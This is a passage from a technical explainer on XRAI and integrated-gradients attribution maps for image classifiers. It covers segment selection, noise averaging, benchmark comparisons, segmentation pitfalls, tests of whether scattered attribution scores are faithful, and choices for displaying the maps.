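The example suggests a reason, which is that the union formula favours small additions, whether or not they matter, once the mask contains the strongest region. With the face in the mask, the union formula gives 1.60 for the whole cat, 1.20 for the background and 0.67 for the dog, so the order stays the same. But suppose the pool also contains a 20-pixel piece of wall whose scores sum to zero. Adding it to the face would lower the average only from 3.50 to 3.18, so the union formula would choose it before the rest of the cat. The first formula gives it a gain of zero, so it would come after the cat.

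The footnote refers readers to the public code for details. The repository was last changed in March 2024, and PAIR had archived it by June 2025. Anyone comparing new results with the 2019 figures should check which formula the installed version uses, because that line of code alone could cause a difference.

### How much noise averaging removes

The following calculations use elementary statistics and don't come from a published test of XRAI.

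If the errors of $n$ pixels are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the error of their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For a segment of 400 pixels, that is 5% of the error of a single pixel. But errors in IG maps need not be independent, because neighbouring pixels share most of their routes through the network. If every two pixels in the segment have errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the average has an error of

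$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

A correlation of 0.05 leaves 23% of the error in a segment of 400 pixels, more than four times as much as with independent errors. Increasing the segment to 4,000 pixels reduces this only to 22%, because the expression never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}$.

| New pixels | Error left if independent | Error left if correlation is 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22% | 31% |
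| 400 | 5% | 23% |
| 4,000 | 1.6% | 22% |

At edges, where positive and negative scores alternate, the errors are negatively correlated. They cancel faster than independent errors would if both signs fall within the same segment, which helps XRAI. In the XRAI paper's two-pixel simulation, for example, either pixel's score can be badly wrong, but the two scores always sum to 1.

Averaging does not reduce an error that all the pixels in a segment share. In the capped model of an object and the sky, the sky's pixels all have the same spurious score, so the average over a sky segment equals that score. XRAI would rank the object first if its credit per pixel is higher, but the sky would still have a clearly positive value.

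Averages over fewer pixels are noisier, and XRAI makes this worse by always picking the highest average. Suppose 100 candidates each add 20 new pixels, none of which matters to the model, and the pixels' errors are independent. The highest of the 100 averages will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, or 0.56 times the standard deviation of a single pixel's error. With 400 new pixels per candidate, it would be about 0.13 times. A large segment that does matter, with a true average of 0.3 on the same scale, would usually score higher than the large irrelevant candidates but lower than the best of the small ones.

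Widening reduces this problem in the first round. A patch of 4 by 5 pixels grows to as many as 14 by 15, so even the smallest segments start with up to 210 pixels. In later rounds, the mask covers parts of the remaining segments, and a segment with only 20 uncovered pixels is ranked by the average of those 20. A high rank for an isolated sliver in the middle of a region map is therefore poor evidence that the model uses it.

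Even without noise, a segment's total can differ from its effect on the output. Kapishnikov and colleagues base the selection on completeness, arguing that regions that contribute to the class should have high positive totals and unrelated regions should have totals near zero. But completeness fixes only the sum over the whole image. In the capped model, the object's scores sum to two thirds, while removing the object lowers the output from 1 to 0.5 and adding it to a black image raises the output by 1.

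### The results from 2019

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared XRAI with IG and Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM takes the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer, weights each one by its average gradient and enlarges the result to the size of the image. For ResNet50 those maps are only 7 by 7 cells, so Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs. The first two columns of the table give the areas under the information curves for ResNet50, and the third gives an AUC for how well each method's maps pick out the object in images from the ImageNet segmentation dataset.

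| Method | SIC | AIC | Localisation AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.728 | 0.836 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.727 | 0.742 |
| IG, black and white | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.729 |
| IG, black | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.710 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.552 | – |

XRAI did far better than the IG maps it starts from. XRAI and Grad-CAM roughly tied on the information curves, with Grad-CAM slightly ahead on SIC. On the Inception network, XRAI led Grad-CAM by 0.017 on SIC and 0.003 on AIC. In both cases the scoring suits methods that mark connected regions. The edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, scored higher on AIC than IG with a black baseline.

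The gap in localisation is much wider, and XRAI also did best on the other two measures. Its F1 score was 0.786, compared with 0.715 for Grad-CAM and 0.681 for IG with both baselines, and it had the lowest mean absolute error. This is to be expected, since XRAI takes its outlines from a segmentation algorithm. Objects often differ in colour from their surroundings, so a map made of colour segments fits their contours better than Grad-CAM's 7 by 7 grid can, even if both methods rank the same areas highest.

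The published tables lack a control that would separate the two effects, such as giving XRAI's selection step random scores or the edge detector's output and measuring how much of the improvement remains. *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography* (2022) comes closer, because it applies the same region step to the pixel maps of several methods and compares each method's top-ranked regions with outlines in the scans. Since the segmentation is constant, differences between the results must come from the pixel scores. The comparison is still with outlines, so it tests plausibility rather than faithfulness.

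The example images in the XRAI paper show a difference in behaviour that the averages don't show. As the displayed area grows, Grad-CAM tends to expand from one spot, and in a picture with two objects that spot may be the space between them. XRAI can add regions in separate places. On a Sussex spaniel, it highlights both eyes and the snout independently, while Grad-CAM starts with one eye and expands outwards. On a leopard, XRAI adds the face first, which is already enough for a correct classification, and then the body.

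The two methods often agree on medical images. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, which concerns signs of tuberculosis on chest radiographs, shows both maps for five images that the model correctly called abnormal and five that it wrongly called abnormal. The maps generally mark similar regions and occasionally differ in extent and severity. Ten selected images can't show which map is right where they differ, but the agreement on the false alarms gives a radiologist a plausible first place to look for the cause of the error.

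### Newer models

The 2019 tests used convolutional networks, and there is little evidence on how XRAI performs with current architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) tests IG, XRAI's usual input, on convolutional networks and vision transformers. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored at least 0.92 in the pointing game. IG and plain gradients fell to between 0.58 and 0.67 on several kinds of vision transformer, but recovered on MobileViT-v2, a hybrid that includes convolutions.

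It is unclear how much of this loss would carry over to XRAI. The pointing game depends on a single pixel, so one stray extreme score can turn a hit into a miss. Averaging over a segment would dilute that score, but if the transformer's gradients consistently mark the wrong area, averaging would preserve the mistake.

*Matching-Based Few-Shot Semantic Segmentation Models Are Interpretable by Design* (2025) tests XRAI on models that see a few labelled examples of a class and then outline that class in a new image. For one of these models, SANSA, XRAI was the strongest gradient-based method in the main comparison. In a larger test with five examples per class, XRAI's insertion area exceeded its deletion area by 10 to 32 points out of 100 across six combinations of model and dataset. A random ranking would give a difference near zero if both tests filled the hidden areas in the same way, so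 XRAI's ranking carries information about these models. The differences can't be compared between models because they also depend on how well each model segments.

XRAI was the only gradient-based method in that work's larger test because these methods require so much computation at that scale. A fourth model, INSID3, computes its output through discrete steps that have no gradient, so IG cannot produce scores for XRAI to group.

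*Benchmarking Vision Transformers and CNNs for Thermal Photovoltaic Fault Detection* (2025) applies XRAI to a Swin-Tiny transformer that recognises faults in thermal images of solar panels. It relates the highlighted regions to what thermal physics would predict, but does not test the maps, which cover only correctly classified images. Hot spots stand out in colour, so a segmentation algorithm would tend to outline them whatever the network did, which makes a match with physics less reassuring.

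### Newer segmenters

XRAI's segmentation step is more visibly dated than the rest of the method, and the selection rule doesn't require Felzenszwalb's algorithm. Segment Anything (SAM), a neural network that outlines objects and their parts, is the usual candidate to replace it. Tests on other region methods suggest that the choice of segmentation algorithm matters a great deal.

*AttributionLab* (2023) examines LIME, which hides random sets of segments, records the model's output and fits a linear model to estimate each segment's influence. LIME failed a faithfulness test with Felzenszwalb's segments at one setting and with segments from Quickshift, another classical algorithm, at a second setting. It passed at both settings with SAM's segments, so the result depended on the segmenter.

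*Less is More* (2025) similarly isolates the effect of the segmenter. Its method searches for a small set of regions sufficient for the model's prediction, and the paper keeps the objective and the search fixed while replacing SLICO, which groups pixels by colour and position, with SAM. The model's response rises much earlier when SAM's regions are revealed, provided they are fine-grained and line up with the evidence the model uses. SAM's regions overlap, so the method first has to split them into smaller pieces. XRAI could skip that step because its selection rule already handles overlapping segments.

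Better object outlines don't guarantee this alignment. If a classifier recognises huskies partly by the snow, or a car by its shadow on the road, a clean outline of the dog or the car leaves out part of the evidence. Replacing XRAI's colour segments with SAM's would probably increase its overlap with human outlines even if it didn't improve faithfulness, so overlap is a poor test of whether the replacement made XRAI more faithful.

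*Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) broadens the comparison to every combination of several segmentation, sampling, perturbation and attribution choices on three convolutional networks. It compares a 7 by 7 grid of squares with 49 SLIC segments, which follow colour and position. It concludes, as its full title states, that segmentation and smoothing affect quality more than the choice of perturbation method does. XRAI computes its scores from gradients rather than by perturbing the image, so this result supports only the general warning that comparing two region methods with different segmenters may mostly compare the segmenters.

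### Where the segments mislead

XRAI's segments follow colour and not the model, and this causes several kinds of error that better pixel scores would not cure.

Segmentation can miss a feature that has low contrast with its surroundings. *Re-purposing SAM into Efficient Visual Projectors for MLLM-Based Referring Image Segmentation* (2025) observes that SLIC often merges foreground and background because it uses only position and colour. Felzenszwalb's algorithm also compares colours, so it can make the same mistake. Suppose a brown bird of 100 pixels sits in a brown hedge, and its scores sum to +0.50. As its own segment, the bird has a gain of 5 per 1,000 pixels. Merged with 900 pixels of hedge whose scores sum to zero, it has a gain of 0.5 per 1,000 pixels. If the merged region still ranks high, the map shows an area ten times the size of the bird, most of it hedge. Using six scales helps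 only if at least one of them separates the bird from the hedge.

The widening step puts thin features at a disadvantage. A wire 2 pixels wide and 40 long has 80 pixels. Adding 5 pixels on every side turns it into a band of up to 12 by 50, or 600 pixels, 87% of which are surroundings. If the wire's scores sum to +0.40 and its surroundings contribute nothing, the gain falls from 5 per 1,000 pixels to 0.67. A mark of 4 by 4 pixels is below the 20-pixel minimum, so it can appear only as part of a larger region. That may be harmless in photographs of dogs, but the decisive lesion in a medical image may be that small.

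The opposite error occurs when the model relies on only part of an evenly coloured object. For example, a black cat of 1,000 pixels may form a single segment at every scale, while the model recognises it only by the tips of its ears. If 50 pixels in the ear tips have scores that sum to +0.50 and the rest score zero, XRAI gives the whole cat an average of 0.0005 per pixel and marks all of it equally. *AttributionLab* describes the same effect in LIME, which spreads one averaged value over every pixel of a segment. A model that used the whole cat would produce the same map if its scores had the same sum, so a crisp outline of an object in a region map is not evidence that the model recognises the whole object.

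Averaging can also erase a real effect. In the checkerboard model from earlier, which adds the brightness of every second pixel and subtracts the rest, the scores in an evenly grey segment sum to zero. This is correct for the whole segment, because blacking it out doesn't change the output. But the model is extremely sensitive to the pattern within the segment, and a network that relies on fine texture could behave similarly. The region map would then omit texture that the pixel map would show.

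Two simple checks expose many of these errors. The first is to check whether the signed pixel scores inside each top-ranked region are spread out or come from one corner. The second is to repeat the selection with different segments, such as a coarse grid or a few other scales, while keeping the pixel scores unchanged. Borders that move with the segmentation are not evidence about the model. If the highest-ranked area stays in roughly the same place, its location at least doesn't depend on the segmentation.

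### Segments that follow the gradient

A different remedy is to let the model influence the segment borders. *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* (2024) criticises Felzenszwalb's algorithm, and XRAI's use of it, for giving users little control over the number and size of segments. It proposes clustering the network's internal activations instead, so that each segment groups pixels the network represents similarly.

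*SWAG*, by Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues, computes one guided gradient map, a version of the plain gradient that also blocks negative signals at each ReLU on the backward pass. It takes the largest absolute value among each pixel's three colour channels and averages these values within about 300 SLIC segments. The segments can come from the image, the gradient map or both. When they come from both, SLIC adds the difference in gradient value to its usual measure of distance between pixels, so borders also form between areas of high and low sensitivity.

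Hartley and colleagues compared SWAG with XRAI in the deletion test, where a lower score is better, and timed both on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Method | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Seconds, VGG16 | Seconds, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.105 | 0.137 | 31.10 | 30.57 |
| SWAG, image segments | 0.092 | 0.119 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SWAG, image and gradient | 0.084 | 0.109 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
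| SWAG, gradient segments | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

SWAG is more than 150 times as fast because it needs only one forward and backward pass. The steady improvement down the table supports the idea that colour borders reduce accuracy. But when SWAG uses ordinary image segments, its advantage over XRAI is less consistent on other datasets. The two nearly tied on photographs of birds (0.062 against 0.063 with ResNet50), and XRAI did better on dog breeds (0.117 against 0.123).

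The deletion test also favors finer-grained maps. Guided gradients without grouping scored 0.051 and 0.074, better than every region method, so part of SWAG's lead may come from its smaller regions. Hartley and colleagues found that adding segments kept improving the deletion score, but the maps became worse at locating whole objects beyond 200 to 300 segments.

SWAG's scores also depend heavily on the choice of guided gradients. With plain gradients in the same image segments, the deletion score on ResNet50 worsened from 0.119 to 0.190, no better than the 0.188 for an edge detector and close to the 0.210 for random noise. Because SWAG averages absolute values, positive and negative scores can't cancel. In the cat and dog example, the dog could rank near the top of a SWAG map for "cat".

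Segments built from the gradient may also keep more noise. Averaging removes noise best when a segment mixes pixels with unrelated errors, but a segmenter that groups pixels by their scores will tend to put specks with large errors together. Colour segments avoid this problem because, except near edges, an image's colours contain no information about the direction of the errors in its attribution map.

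## Testing whether scattered scores reflect what the model uses

IG adds up the output's sensitivity to a pixel over the whole path, so it can give credit to a pixel that affects the output in the half-faded images but not in the full photograph. That score can accurately reflect sensitivity along the path without showing whether the model relies on the pixel in the photograph. In the capped model, for example, the sky receives a third of the total attribution, yet blacking it out doesn't change the output.

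The result also depends on what else is visible. The model doesn't need the sky while the object is visible, but the sky alone is enough to produce half the output. Some experiments remove pixels to test whether the model needs them, while others keep only those pixels to test whether they are enough. The two kinds of experiment can lead to opposite conclusions about the same scattered scores.

### Scores that depend on distant images

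The two-pixel simulation in the XRAI paper shows that the path can make IG scores misleading. Both pixels matter equally at the peak, yet IG sometimes gave one of them a score of zero. The artificial functions differ only away from the peak, so the differences in score don't reflect the model's behavior at the image itself. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest that different starting weights or learning rates could cause similar differences between real networks. The plain gradient does no better, since it is zero for both pixels at the peak.

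These functions are deliberately rough, and a trained network may behave more regularly between a black image and a photograph. The simulation shows that such errors are possible, but not how common they are. Both pixels in the simulation matter, so it is better evidence of missing scores than of spurious ones.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result that applies to every complete and linear attribution method, including IG. Suppose a user has only the attribution map and wants to know whether the output changes when one pixel varies within a small range around its value. For any behaviour in that range and any score, some network has that behaviour and gives the pixel that score, provided that the baseline lies outside the range and the class of networks is rich enough to include simple piecewise linear functions.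 No rule based on the scores can then beat random guessing across all these networks, because its guaranteed hit rate is no higher than its worst false-alarm rate.

A pixel's IG score doesn't show how much a small change to that pixel would alter the output. If a model's only input is a pixel with a brightness of 0.8 and the baseline is black, the score is the output at 0.8 minus the output at 0. If the output climbs from 0 to 1 by a brightness of 0.5 and then stays level, the score is 1, although the output doesn't change between 0.7 and 0.9. If the output stays at 0 until 0.7 and reaches 1 at 0.8, the score is again 1, but slightly lowering the brightness from 0.8 would sharply reduce the output. If the output falls from 0 to −1 at 0.7 and climbs back to 0 at 0.8, the score is 0, even though the output is just as sensitive to the pixel near 0.8.

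In all three cases, the score equals the effect of blacking out the pixel. The theorem concerns smaller changes, so it doesn't rule out using IG to predict the effect of setting a pixel to its baseline value. The prediction is exact if each pixel affects the output separately. It can be wrong when pixels interact, as the object and sky do in the capped model.

The theorem also covers the worst case, which ordinary training might never produce, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets of tables and images. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples, sampling ten pixels per image. They varied each pixel by up to 10% of its range in either direction and counted it as important if the output varied more than it did for 80% of pixels. On images, IG identified the important pixels about as well as random guessing. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME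 did no better.

This is strong evidence that a single pixel's score is a poor guide to the effect of small changes in that pixel, but weaker evidence about groups of pixels. When the researchers varied pixels by less than 1%, the output sometimes didn't change within the computer's numerical precision. A useful test of scattered scores therefore has to alter many pixels at once.

### Parts of the image that cannot matter

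Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, designed a test in which part of the correct answer is known. They arranged four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier. The class score for the top left photograph can't depend on the other three, so any attribution to them is wrong.

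IG was nearly perfect on both VGG11 and ResNet18 and gave no attribution to the disconnected photographs. The bottom right photograph showed the same class as the top left one, which caused errors in Grad-CAM's attributions but not in IG's.

IG was bound to pass DiFull because it has the Sensitivity(b) property. The result shows that IG doesn't scatter scores over pixels with no connection to the output. But nearly every pixel in an ordinary network has such a connection, so DiFull can't show whether the scattered scores in an ordinary network are spurious.

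The scatter appears when a single network processes the whole grid, a setting called GridPG. The test measures the share of positive attribution that falls inside the photograph of the target class, so an even spread across the grid gives 0.25. For gradient-based methods applied to the input pixels, including IG, positive scores were nearly as likely to fall outside that photograph as inside it.

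The network pools evidence from the entire grid, so the other photographs can affect the output, and the outside scores may reflect that influence. In an example from Rao and colleagues, two breeds of dog appear in opposite corners, and covering parts of one dog changes the class score for the other because the two share low-level features.

Rao and colleagues also blurred the IG maps from VGG11 with a Gaussian kernel 257 pixels wide, on grids of 448 by 448 pixels. The blurred maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the network's last layer. A blur this wide averages signed scores over a large neighbourhood, so its success suggests that positive and negative specks largely cancel outside the right photograph, while positive scores dominate inside it. If so, a lone positive speck is weak evidence that the surrounding area supports the class. Its own score could still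 be correct, as it would be in a linear model with alternating weights.

### Confident predictions from scattered pixels

Other experiments show that scattered pixels can strongly affect a network's prediction. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, reduced CIFAR-10 photographs to 5% of their pixels, about 51 of 1,024. They masked pixels one at a time, each time choosing the pixel whose removal reduced the network's confidence the least. The remaining pixels look meaningless to people. Four participants classified 100 of these images with an average accuracy of 19%, compared with 10% for guessing.

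The networks had no such difficulty. The table shows the results for ResNet18.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 95.2% |
| Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| Full | Random 5% of pixels | 10.1% |
| Selected 5% of pixels | Selected 5% of pixels | 95.0% |
| Random 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels | 51.3% |

The original network was on average slightly more confident about the selected pixels than about the full photographs. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed only 9% of an image on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels were near the image borders, and in a picture of a pizza they clustered on the plate's outline and the table.

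These experiments keep only the selected pixels, so they show that those pixels are enough for the prediction, but not that they are necessary when the whole photograph is visible. A second selection procedure found different sufficient pixels, so there is no single correct set. The sets also depend on the network. Another ResNet18, trained in the same way from different starting weights, classified the first network's selected pixels with only 25.8% accuracy.

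Carter and colleagues conclude from the fourth row of the table that the selected pixels contain real statistical signals, because a new network can learn from them. But part of the new network's accuracy may come from the positions of the remaining pixels. The selection depends on the class the first network predicted, so the positions alone could reveal the class. Keeping the positions and scrambling the colours would test this.

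It's also unclear how far these results apply to the specks in an IG map, because the procedure selected pixels by repeated masking, not by their IG scores. A scattered score can be correct, but scatter isn't evidence that it is, since the random pixels were also scattered and were useless to the original network.

Carter and colleagues cite *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which gives a broader reason to expect networks to rely on patterns that look like noise. It argues that the tiny changes that fool a classifier exploit features that help predict the class, even though people can't see them. If a network uses such features, some of the scattered scores in its maps could be correct. But knowing that such features exist isn't enough to identify which scores in a particular map correspond to them.

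### Cleaner gradients after adversarial training

Adversarial training shows a network images with tiny changes designed to fool it, so that it learns to resist such changes. Kim, Seo and colleagues cite three papers from 2018 and 2019 as reporting that networks trained this way have much cleaner gradient maps. They take this as support for their view that ordinary networks retain irrelevant features.

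The cleaner maps have two possible explanations. The ordinary network may have relied on fine patterns that the adversarially trained network learned to ignore, so at least some of the scattered scores were correct. Alternatively, adversarial training may have removed irregular gradients that had little to do with the prediction, so many of the scattered scores were spurious. As with the smoother activation functions discussed earlier, comparing the maps can't show which explanation is right, because they describe two different models. A direct test would alter the pixels that received scattered scores and measure how the ordinary network's output changes.

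A robust network can also rely on scattered pixels. Carter and colleagues found that one trained on CIFAR-10 made confident predictions from sparse subsets of pixels that look meaningless to people.

It has been unclear since at least 2017 whether scattered scores reflect what the model uses. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov and colleagues (2017) attributed noisy maps to noisy gradients, but called this a conjecture and asked for further evidence. They noted that their smoothing might work for other reasons, such as random noise affecting some textures more than others. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025), discussing gradient-based maps in general rather than IG in particular, still say it is uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method.

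It seems most plausible that networks use some fine, scattered detail but that IG locates it poorly. The single-pixel experiments and the success of heavy blurring both suggest that the scores are more informative added up than read individually.

### A procedure for one image

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly, which they found can work better than complex attribution methods. One could apply this to the specks in a single map as follows.

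1. Check that the map has converged, and choose the class logit as the output to measure.
2. Recompute the map with other baselines and at least one other path, and note which specks recur.
3. Select the low-scoring, scattered pixels outside the main object, and separate the positive scores from the negative ones.
4. Replace only the positive specks and measure the output. Restore them and do the same with the negative ones.
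5. Replace equally many random pixels from the same part of the image, matched to the specks in brightness. Repeat this with 99 different random sets.
6. Hide the main object and repeat steps 4 and 5.
7. Replace whole regions, and compare each result with that for a region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the background.
8. Repeat steps 4 to 7 with a different replacement, such as the average of the surrounding pixels instead of black.

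Positive and negative specks need separate tests because their effects can cancel. Replacing them all at once could leave the output unchanged even if every score were correct.

The random sets show how much replacing that many pixels changes the output when the pixels are chosen without the map. If the map were no better than a random choice, the specks would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a larger drop than all 99 random sets. The random sets have to match the specks in brightness because, with a black baseline, IG multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. The specks are therefore likely to be brighter than average, and blacking out bright pixels changes the image more.

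Specks that recur across baselines and paths don't depend heavily on one arbitrary choice. Their recurrence doesn't prove that the model relies on those pixels, though, because the different paths all end at the same photograph and may share the same irregular gradients.

### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives a "heron" logit of 12 to a photograph of a heron and 0 to a black image. The photograph is 224 by 224 pixels. The heron covers 10,000 of them and the background covers the other 40,176. The integrated-gradients scores sum to +11 on the heron and +1 on the background.

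The background contains 2,000 positive specks with an average score of 0.003, for a total of +6. It also contains 2,000 negative specks that total −5.5, and the remaining background pixels total +0.5. If the model were linear, blacking out the positive specks would lower the logit by 6, while blacking out all 4,000 specks would lower it by only 0.5.

The first check is to count how many specks reappear with a white baseline. By chance, about 100 of the new map's 2,000 strongest positive background scores would coincide with the original specks. An overlap of 1,200 would mean that most specks remain when the baseline changes, whereas an overlap of 110 would mean that the baseline largely determines where they fall.

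The table gives four possible results of blacking out the positive specks.

| Drop in logit: specks | Drop in logit: random sets | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 0.1 to 0.5 | The model relies on the specks about as much as their scores indicate |
| 2.0 | 0.1 to 0.5 | The model relies on them, but the scores are too large |
| 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | The scores are spurious for this image and replacement |
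| 4.8 | 4.1 to 5.3 | Black dots disturb the model wherever they are, so the test is inconclusive |

The third result needs a follow-up, because the specks could be back-up evidence, which the model uses only when the heron is hidden. Suppose hiding the heron lowers the logit from 12 to 4. If blacking out the specks then lowers it by another 2.5, while blacking out random sets of pixels lowers it by at most 0.5, the specks are back-up evidence. Their scores are still spurious for the original photograph, but they reflect something the model has learned. If blacking out the specks again has no more effect than blacking out random pixels, there is no sign that the model uses them even as back-up.

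The regional test can give a different answer. Suppose many of the specks lie in a reed bed whose scores sum to +0.8. Blurring the whole reed bed lowers the logit by 2.5, while blurring an equally large patch of water lowers it by 0.2. If blacking out the specks alone had little effect, the model probably recognises the reeds from a texture that survives the loss of scattered pixels. The map then correctly shows that something in the reeds matters, but its individual specks don't show which feature the model uses.

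### Altered images and unfamiliar damage

Replacing part of an image may change the output because the model has lost evidence or because the altered image looks unlike its training data. The results for random pixels in the CIFAR-10 table suggest how large the second effect can be. With a random 5% of the pixels, the original ResNet18 was no better than chance, while a network trained on such images reached 51.3% accuracy, so the images still contained useful information that the original network couldn't use.

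Scattered replacements are especially disruptive. Blacking out 2,000 isolated pixels creates 8,000 borders between altered and unaltered pixels, whereas blacking out a square of about the same area creates roughly 180. Kapishnikov and colleagues point out that such sharp borders can have unintended effects on a classifier.

The deletion test can favour grainy maps. If the highest-scoring pixels are scattered, the test soon covers the photograph with dots, and the model's output may drop sharply because of the dots. With a region map, the test first removes one patch and leaves the rest of the photograph intact. A good deletion score for a pixel map is therefore weak evidence that the model uses those pixels, unless the map also scores clearly better than an equally grainy control.

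Replacing an isolated pixel with the average colour of its neighbours makes the image look more natural, but the network may be able to recover the removed information. This method therefore tends to understate the importance of scattered pixels, whereas black dots tend to overstate it. A result is more trustworthy if both methods produce it.

Another approach is to retrain the network on altered images so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Kim, Seo and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 in a test called remove and retrain. They set the pixels that each method ranked highest to a constant value, trained new networks at five levels of removal and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A lower area means the removed pixels held more useful information. IG scored 0.543 and a random ranking 0.556, so removing IG's top pixels reduced accuracy only slightly more than removing random ones.

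A retrained network can learn to use whatever evidence remains, so this result doesn't show that the original network ignored those pixels. The test measures how replaceable the pixels are in the dataset. Retraining avoids giving the network unfamiliar images, but it also means testing a different model.

A replacement test can also miss features that are absent from the photograph. Bacha and George trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the corner of the sheep photographs. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep, because there was no square to highlight. Painting the empty corner red could change the output, but blacking it out or blurring it might not. A negative result therefore applies only to the replacements tried.

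### Compressed size and connected regions

Information curves may have the opposite bias to the deletion test. Scattered sharp pixels on a blurred background are harder to compress than one connected patch, so a grainy map could score worse just because it is grainy.

Kapishnikov and colleagues' argument against counting pixels, described earlier, is reasonable because a grainy map can sample a large part of the image with few pixels. They also argue that cluttered displays take more mental effort to read. That is a reason to prefer a legible map, but it is unrelated to whether the map matches what the model uses.

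Compressed size also includes bytes that record where the sharp pixels are against the blurred background, which is unrelated to the photograph's content. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the positions of 1,000 randomly chosen pixels take about 880 bytes on average, even with an ideal code. The position of a 32 by 32 square takes about 2 bytes. An irregular region needs more than a square but far less than scattered pixels. For comparison, the colours of 1,000 pixels take 3,000 bytes before compression.

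At the same file size, a grainy map may therefore have restored less of the photograph than a region map. The calculation doesn't show how large the bias is in practice, because WebP isn't an ideal code and IG's specks tend to follow edges, which makes their positions easier to predict than random ones.

The checks in the XRAI paper can't rule out this bias. Randomly ordered pixels scored poorly, which Kapishnikov and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of pixels matters. But the positions of random pixels also take the most data to encode, so they would score poorly for that reason too. Kapishnikov and colleagues also support the curves by noting that they agree with visual impressions and with tests against object outlines, but both of those tend to favour connected regions as well.

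Better controls would be as scattered or clustered as the map being tested. For XRAI, the control could add the same segments in random order. For IG, it could be the map from a different photograph, which has similar specks in places unrelated to the image being tested. Plotting the results against both area and compressed size would show whether the ranking of the methods depends on which axis is used.

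## Displaying the map and trading precision for legibility

To display an attribution map, software converts tens of thousands of signed scores into colours and brightness, and the same scores can look sparse or cluttered depending on the conversion. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues keep the scores fixed and change only how they are displayed. Ideally, a pixel with twice the attribution would look twice as bright, but they note that this is hard to achieve exactly because people don't perceive brightness linearly.

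### Sign or magnitude

A display can show positive and negative scores in different colours or show only their absolute values. Absolute values can hide large differences between models. For example, two linear models with opposite weights produce identical maps of absolute scores, although any change to the image that raises one model's output lowers the other's.

If the map keeps the signs, its colour scale should be centred on zero. If the scale ran from the lowest score to the highest, say from −1 to 3, the middle colour would mean +1, and a pixel with a score of zero would look like evidence against the class. *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, centres the scale on zero by default for signed values. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues use green for positive scores and red for negative ones, colours that many colour-blind people struggle to tell apart. The default in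 Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* is green and pink.

Negative scores can add clutter without adding much information. In the fireboat photograph, they always occurred next to positive scores on the same feature. In other images, a whole feature may count against the class. Nobody can know in advance which case applies, so Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues advise showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove mostly redundant. Google Cloud shows only positive scores by default. In the photograph of a cat and a dog, that setting would hide the dog's negative scores and leave its positive specks, even though the dog's scores sum to a negative number.

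### Brightness range and clipping

The simplest way to display the map is to give the largest score a brightness of 255, the maximum on an 8-bit scale, and scale the others in proportion. The scores span such a wide range that only the few highest are bright enough to see, and the pixels that look black account for most of the attribution.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues ranked the positive scores in the fireboat map and found the pixel at which the running total reached 75% of the attribution. The largest score was about 25 times this pixel's. The pixel therefore has a brightness of about 10, which viewers can't distinguish from black.

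Clipping caps the scores at a threshold $c$ before scaling them:

$$b_i = 255 \cdot \frac{\min(A_i, c)}{c}$$

Here $A_i$ is a positive score and $b_i$ its brightness. With $c$ at the 99th percentile, the highest remaining value is about 5 times the weaker pixel's score, so that pixel's brightness rises from about 10 to about 50 and it becomes visible. But the top 1% of pixels all look the same, although the strongest has five times the score of the weakest among them.

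Clipping also brightens spurious scores. A speck whose score is a fiftieth of the largest goes from a brightness of 5 to about 25. An unclipped map can therefore look clean simply because a few extreme scores darken everything else. Comparing two attribution methods by eye is fair only if both maps use the same clipping rule.

The lower threshold hides the weakest scores. Google Cloud's sample settings for IG put the lower threshold at the 70th percentile and the upper at the 99.9th, while the defaults in its Java reference, *Package com.google.cloud.aiplatform.v1*, are the 62nd and 99.9th. According to the documentation, the upper threshold excludes higher scores from the highlighted areas rather than capping them, so it helps to check on a test map that the strongest pixels stay visible.

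A percentile threshold keeps a fixed share of the pixels, so a lower threshold at the 70th percentile keeps the top 30% even if the map contains only noise. Scaling each map to its own maximum can also mislead, because a map for a change of 0.01 in the output can look as bright as one for a change of 0.9. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues recommend labelling the map with the class, its score and the sign of the attributions. One of their examples also lists the display settings.

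### Removing specks and filling holes

Two standard image-processing operations, closing and opening, can turn speckle into clearer shapes. Both use a small window, such as 3 by 3 pixels. Closing replaces each pixel with the highest value in its window and then replaces each pixel of the result with the lowest value in its window, which fills small holes. Opening takes the lowest value first and then the highest, which removes small specks. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues apply both operations to reduce clutter.

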